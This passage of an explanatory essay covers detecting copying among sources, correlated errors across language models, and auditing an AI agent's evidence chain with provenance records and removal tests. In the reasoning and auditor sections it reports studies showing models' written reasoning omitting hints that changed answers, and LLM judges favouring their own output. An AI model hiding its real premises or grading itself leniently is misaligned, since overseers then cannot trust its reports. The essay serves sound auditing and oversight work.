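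Suppose one pair of sites in ten involves copying, and two sites agree on eight museums and differ on two. If all eight shared years are correct, the probability of copying falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If six are correct and two are wrong, it rises to about 96 percent. A filter that only counted matching entries would treat both cases the same.

A program can detect copying from shared errors, but identifying the errors depends on knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both in repeated rounds. In their example, five sources name the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third. A majority vote gets three employers wrong. In the first round, the program puts the probability of copying at 99 percent between the copiers and their source, but also at 87 percent between the other two sources, which are independent but share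 three entries. It then gives suspected copies less weight and gets four employers right. Under these revised answers, the entries that the independent sources share are all correct, so the program lowers their probability of copying to 18 percent. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gets all five employers right.

This loop could also reinforce its own mistakes. If the program ignored copying in the first round, a widely copied error would get the most votes and be accepted as true. The copiers would then seem to share only correct entries, so the program would have little evidence of copying in later rounds. Dong and colleagues therefore account for copying from the start.

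Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested the method in *Data Fusion* (2015), using author listings for computer science books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Majority voting gave the right authors for 71 percent of these books, and allowing for copying raised this to 83 percent. Also accounting for each shop's accuracy and the similarity between author lists raised it to 89 percent.

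*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method works less well when sources copy from a reliable one, because there are few mistakes to find. If the sites in the museum example were right 99 percent of the time, a hundred shared correct years would only slightly more than double the odds that one had copied the other. The survey also describes methods that use the history of changes, which can reveal that one site regularly updates its entries just after another does.

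### When independent models make the same mistake

The factor of 40 depends on the assumption that independent mistakes are spread evenly over many wrong answers. But some wrong answers, such as a firm's previous address, are much more common than others. Dong and colleagues extended their model to give common mistakes less weight, but language models make the problem much worse.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

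If two independent websites gave the same wrong answer in 87 percent of the cases where both were wrong, one shared mistake in the museum example would multiply the odds of copying by only 4.8. Language models also tend to fail on the same questions. If two models always failed together, the factor would fall to 1.1, and a shared mistake would be almost no evidence of copying. Models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated, though less than in this extreme case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

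An investigator can correct for mistakes that many models make by using other models as a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often the remaining models do so on the same question. Agreement well above that baseline suggests a connection specific to the pair but doesn't identify it. Kim and colleagues found two models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. One model could be a version of the other, or both could have learned from the same material.

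The baseline helps to find copying, but using it to weight the models' answers would be a mistake. If every model has the same misconception, no pair stands out from the rest, but the models' agreement is still much weaker evidence than independent agreement. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

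### What recorded ancestry leaves out

A record of where each report came from avoids much of this guesswork. If the second pharmacy site had recorded that it took its entry from the first, the developer would know to use 0.700. But such a record may miss other connections, such as two surveys that questioned people from the same unusual population, or two water gauges that shared a faulty power supply.

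Records can also be false. If a system gives independent reports more weight, a source that wants influence has a reason to hide what it copied. Checking that records are authentic doesn't fully solve this, because someone can invent several original observations, each with a genuine record of who submitted it. Some honest sources can't publish their records. For example, two journalists may want to show that their informants are different people without naming them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* suggests cryptographic proofs for such cases, but leaves open how to give every participant a reason to be truthful about where their reports came from.

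Language models make shared origins harder to detect because they can draw on their training when they rewrite a document. A rewrite based only on the document can't add information about the question. Suppose a report says that a bridge opened in 1973, and a model asked only to paraphrase it writes 1937, the correct year. The record would list the report as the paraphrase's only source, although the new date came from somewhere else. Treating the paraphrase as a copy would discard real evidence. But five paraphrases by the same model could all contain the same correction, and counting them as five confirmations would be double counting. The model may even have learned the date from an earlier edition of the same report, and the record wouldn't show that.

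## How can an inference chain be audited?

An audit has to establish what evidence a system's conclusion depends on and how much confidence that evidence justifies. The steps below are in order because most use the results of earlier ones. For example, a program can't find a loop between two wordings of a claim until it has matched them as the same claim.

| Step | What it finds | What it can miss |
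|---|---|---|
| 1. Record what each claim came from | The parents of each report | Sources outside the log, such as a phone call or the model's training |
| 2. Merge claims that mean the same | One claim in two wordings | Unstated premises |
| 3. Look for cycles | Claims that support themselves | Double counting without a loop |
| 4. Trace each report to its roots | Several reports from one observation | Errors that separate roots have in common |
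| 5. Remove each root with all its descendants and rerun | Evidence that the answer depends on | Evidence with a backup |
| 6. Recompute confidence with a stated dependence | How much confidence came from overcounting | A wrong value for the dependence |
| 7. Compare with known outcomes | Overconfidence from any cause | What caused it |

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent has to judge whether an ankle brace speeds up recovery from a sprain. It starts with even odds and cites five reports: the main paper on trial A, a second paper on the same trial, a news story about the main paper, a note the agent wrote a week earlier, and a paper on trial B. The agent gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies them, which brings its odds to 243 to 1, or 99.6 percent confidence.

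### What the record should contain

For each item, a provenance record needs at least the source where the agent found it, its parents (the earlier items it derives from), the time, the transformation that produced it, and the person or model responsible.

| Report | Source | Parent | Time | Transformation | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main paper, trial A | Journal | Trial A data | 2024 | Analysis of all patients | Trial A team |
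| Second paper, trial A | Journal | Trial A data | 2025 | Analysis of patients over 60 | Trial A team |
| News story | News site | Main paper | 2024 | Summary | Journalist |
| Agent's note | Agent's memory | Main paper | 3 March 2026 | Summary | Agent's model, with version and settings |
| Paper, trial B | Journal | Trial B data | 2025 | Analysis of all patients | Trial B team |

The transformation matters because a copy adds no evidence, but a new analysis of the same data may add some. The model matters because several summaries by one model can contain the same mistakes, as the memo readings in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* did.

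Engineers can keep such records in an existing format, the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* standard (2013), which describes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a document or a note. An activity, such as writing a summary, uses some entities and generates others. An agent, in this standard, is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

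A log of an activity's inputs and output doesn't prove that the output derives from every input. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting doesn't derive from that paint, although the artist used it while making the painting. Similarly, if an AI agent opens ten web pages and then writes a sentence, the log shows that it used all ten but not which of them the sentence came from.

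*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a value in the answer to a database query. "Where" provenance is the places the value was copied from, and "why" provenance is all the data that influenced its presence in the answer. Suppose someone asks a database for the recovery times in every trial with more than 500 patients, and one of the answers is 12 days. The "where" provenance is the cell that contains the 12. The "why" provenance also includes the cell with the number of patients, because the trial would not have appeared in the answer if that number had been 500 or lower.

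Citations usually show only where information came from. The agent's old note about the brace may have led it to search for trial A by name, and the final answer could then depend on the note without quoting it. A good record therefore includes each search and what prompted it.

Some tracing tools for AI agents already record much of this. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard so that each call to a model has its own entry containing the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The tool also logs the inputs and outputs of other programs that the agent runs. A user can then ask where an error began and which later results it reached. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the method on a planned system for printing metal parts, in which an AI agent makes a decision for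 each layer and each decision influences the next. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

An auditor also needs to know how reliable each link in the record is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates three ways of establishing a link. The software that runs the agent can log it directly, as when a search returns a document. A person or model can infer it afterwards, for example by judging that a passage supports a claim. The agent can also declare it, for example by adding a citation. Declared links are the weakest, because a cited source may not support the sentence that cites it.

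Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete provenance chain. They also found that descriptions of current tracing systems don't mention any protection against later changes to the log, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever keeps it.

### Does written reasoning show what a model used?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning should count only as a declaration of its premises rather than a record of them, because the model produced that text along with its answer. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

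In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out information that influenced their answers. They asked models questions with and without a hint to the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but these results show that an auditor can't rule out a premise's influence just because the written reasoning omits it.

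A model can also make the opposite error by recognising a relevant fact but not acting on it, as Qwen3.8-27B did with its sources' track records.

An auditor can still use the agent's written reasoning to decide what to test. If the agent mentions only the two trials in its reasoning, the auditor can remove the news story and the note and see whether the agent's confidence changes. In this invented case, the auditor could find the answer in the agent's arithmetic, but most agents don't write down a likelihood ratio for every report.

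### From reports to roots

The agent's old note reads "people recover faster with the brace", and the agent now concludes that the brace speeds up recovery. Once the auditor merges the two claims, the graph has an arrow from the conclusion to itself, which any cycle search will find.

An auditor needs two graphs to check an inference chain. The first links claims without dates, so the auditor can find circular support. The second is the dated record, which the auditor can use to trace claims back to the original evidence. Circular support doesn't appear as a loop in the dated record because its arrows run only forward in time.

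Because of the loop, the note should carry no weight of its own, but the conclusion in this case need not be rejected, since two trials outside the loop support it.

The auditor traces each report back through its parents and finds that four of the five descend from trial A and one from trial B. This works only if the record lists every parent of each item. A review article about both trials, for example, has two roots, and the auditor would miss one of them if the record listed only the article's first parent.

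### Removing a root

The record shows where the reports came from, but not how much the agent's answer depends on them. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can determine this from an ordinary log. To find out, the auditor has to remove the evidence and run the agent again.

Removing one document at a time gives misleading results if its copies remain:

| What the auditor removes | Agent's odds | Agent's confidence |
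|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Main paper on trial A | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Trial A and all four reports that descend from it | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Trial B and its paper | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

Removing only the main paper barely changes the agent's confidence, because the news story and the note still carry its result and the second paper comes from the same patients. The main paper therefore seems unimportant. An auditor can see how much the agent depends on trial A only by removing all four reports.

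Removing trial B reveals a different problem. Trial B is one of only two independent sources, so an agent that counted each trial once would fall from 90 to 75 percent without it. This agent stays at 98.8 percent because it counts trial A four times.

In a real system, the auditor also has to remove any summaries, saved search results and intermediate claims that descend from the root, and restart the agent from a point before it first read any of them. Otherwise, a removed result may still influence which searches the agent runs. Some items need to be rewritten instead of deleted. For example, if the note had drawn on both trials, the agent would have to rewrite it from trial B alone.

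Removing text also makes the prompt shorter and changes its layout, which could affect the answer. The auditor can check this by replacing the reports with irrelevant text of the same length.

The agent's answers may also vary from run to run. Suppose it recommends the brace in 80 percent of runs with a certain root and in 70 percent without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 level, the auditor needs about 290 runs of each version. If the agent states a probability that varies little between runs, far fewer runs may be enough.

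A removal test can miss the effect of a piece of evidence when the remaining evidence is enough to support the same conclusion. Suppose the agent counts each trial once and recommends the brace whenever its confidence is above 70 percent. Removing either trial leaves its confidence at 75 percent, so it still recommends the brace and neither trial seems to matter. The agent stops recommending the brace only when the auditor removes both trials. An auditor can test pairs of roots, but 12 roots would require 66 tests.

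The model may also have learned about trial A during training, and removing documents can't undo that. A simple check is to run the agent with no documents. If it still favours the brace, part of its confidence comes from training or from a general expectation that braces help, and an auditor can't tell which from the record.

### How confident should the agent be?

The news story and the note only summarise the main paper, so the auditor gives them no weight. If the second paper on trial A also adds no evidence, the two roots give odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 percent.

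Giving the second paper no weight may be too strict, since it contains a new analysis. The auditor can give it partial credit by stating a correlation $\rho$ between the errors of the two papers. By the effective-number formula, the papers are together worth $2/(1+\rho)$ independent reports. With $\rho=0.6$, that is 1.25 reports. Adding one for trial B gives

$$3^{1.25+1}\approx 11.8,$$

so the odds are 11.8 to 1 and the justified confidence is about 92 percent.

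That formula is only an approximation for yes-or-no reports. A likelihood ratio of 3 corresponds to reports that are right 75 percent of the time in either direction. By the exact method in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, the second paper should then multiply the odds by

$$\frac{3+\rho}{1+3\rho}.$$

For the brace, the two calculations give nearly the same answers:

| $\rho$ between the trial A papers | Worth of the two papers by the formula | Confidence by the formula | Confidence with yes-or-no reports |
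|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 reports | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If the auditor has no good estimate of $\rho$, they should report a range from 90 to 96 percent. A conclusion in that range would be wrong between once in 10 and once in 28 cases, far more often than the agent's 99.6 percent implies, which is about once in 244. Most of the excess came from the news story and the note, which together multiplied the odds by 9. The second paper inflated them by at most a factor of 3.

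A connection between the two trials could matter more than the choice of $\rho$. If the patients in both trials knew whether they had the brace and judged their own recovery, their hopes could bias both results in the same direction. If the errors of the two trials had a correlation of 0.3, the main paper and trial B would together justify only 84 percent instead of 90. The record would show two separate roots whether or not the errors were correlated.

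When researchers state their assumptions about dependence, other people can dispute them and recalculate. Shiller and colleagues do this for their model of consciousness, which uses 206 indicators of properties such as intelligence and self-modelling. They treat indicators of the same property as conditionally independent, but call this unrealistic and warn that it could lead to double counting. They expect the model's structure to reduce the problem, because related indicators affect the result only through the property they share. If certainty about that property would multiply the odds of consciousness by 3, its indicators can't multiply the odds by more than 3, however many there are. This limit doesn't prevent double counting when a common cause affects indicators of several properties, because the model then counts the cause's effect separately through each property.

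Last, the auditor compares the agent's stated confidence with what turned out to be true. One case isn't enough, so the auditor needs similar questions whose answers are now known. In 100 conclusions stated with 99.6 percent confidence, a calibrated agent would usually make no mistakes. An agent that is right only 92 percent of the time would make about eight, which would clearly show that its confidence was inflated.

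Known outcomes are much less useful for choosing $\rho$. Distinguishing a true rate of 92 percent from one of 90 percent takes more than 1,600 cases, all with a similar mixture of papers and trials. An auditor can also include cases with invented data and no real effect, as in the shuffled bakery sales, to see how often the whole chain produces a false discovery.

### Who should do the audit?

An auditor will often want to use a language model to merge claims and judge whether a passage supports a conclusion. The model may misinterpret a passage the same way the agent did, particularly if both come from the same company.

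Suppose one in ten of an agent's inference chains has a serious fault, and the auditing model never raises a false alarm. If the auditing model catches 80 percent of the faults, about 2 percent of the chains it approves are faulty. If it shares many of the agent's blind spots and catches only 40 percent, about 6 percent are faulty, although the approved chains look the same in both cases.

Researchers have mostly studied a related problem called self-preference, in which a model rates its own output higher than it deserves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model's revisions to its own text made the text more fluent but also increased this bias. An agent that checks and rewrites its own reasoning could have the same problem.

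The bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may in fact be better than the alternatives. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from real differences in quality by using independent quality ratings from three "gold" judges. These judges are themselves language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), so any preferences they share with the model under test will look like quality.

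Much of the self-preference measured in LLM judges may reflect uncertainty rather than bias. On hard questions, judges struggle to tell good answers from bad ones, and their mistakes can look like favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a study by Roytburg and others that attributes roughly 90 percent of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

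Choosing a different model from the same company may not remove whatever bias remains. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges preferred models from their own family, and one in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

Adding judges doesn't remove errors they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of the same model behaviour by people and by language models. The language models' ratings tended to agree with what each model had reported about itself, but the human ratings did not. The language models' ratings of wordiness also tracked response length much more closely, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.44 for people. Agreement between an all-model panel and a model's self-description can therefore be mistaken for independent confirmation.

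Auditing matters when a company publishes measurements made by its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Readers can therefore allow for bias, but they can't tell from the disclosure how large any bias is or in which direction it goes. Having people or another company's models rate a random sample of the same work would help to estimate both. A constant bias would affect the monthly figures more than the increase between them, while a bias that changed between February and August could affect both.

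For an audit, shared mistakes are probably a bigger concern than self-preference. A model with no preference for its own work can still accept a false step for the same reason the agent did. The votes of Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, even though none of the judges had written the sentences they were classifying.

The auditor can reduce the effect of a language model's misunderstandings by leaving some of the work to an ordinary program, which doesn't share them. The program can find cycles, follow parents back to their roots and recompute the odds. The auditor can then test the model on the remaining work by mixing sound chains with chains that contain planted faults, such as a reworded copy or a conclusion disguised as a premise. The share of planted faults that the model finds and the share of sound chains that it wrongly flags are direct evidence of how far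 to trust it. People should still check some real chains, because planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

### What does an audit cost?

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives costs for one narrow kind of audit, which tests whether a count-once instruction helps a particular model. The audit takes 5,952 requests, half with the instruction and half without. The full experiment used 14,400 requests per model and cost between $0.43 for GPT-6 Luna and $80.06 for Claude Opus 5.5 at batch prices. If every request cost the same, the audit alone would cost about $33 for Opus.

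Those requests were single questions with short prompts. An agent that searches and reads for several minutes costs more per run, and a removal test needs many runs. If each run of the brace agent cost 20 cents, 290 runs with all the evidence and another 290 for each of the two trials removed would cost $174. With 12 roots instead of two, the test would cost $754, even without removing any roots in pairs.

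Tracing individual words or short spans of text produces the most detailed log but uses the most resources, according to Wang and colleagues. They suggest matching the level of detail to the risk. For a low-risk search tool, it may be enough to check afterwards which source supports each claim, while an agent that can take consequential actions may need live tracking of every value it passes to another program.

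None of these figures includes the time people spend checking merged claims or finding out what happened in past cases. It therefore makes sense to start with the record, the roots and a recalculation, which need no new runs of the agent. For the brace, these three steps are enough to show that four of the five reports come from one trial and that the justified confidence is somewhere between 84 and 96 percent. A clinic that would recommend the brace at any confidence above 70 percent would make the same decision throughout that range, so it has little reason to pay for hundreds of reruns.
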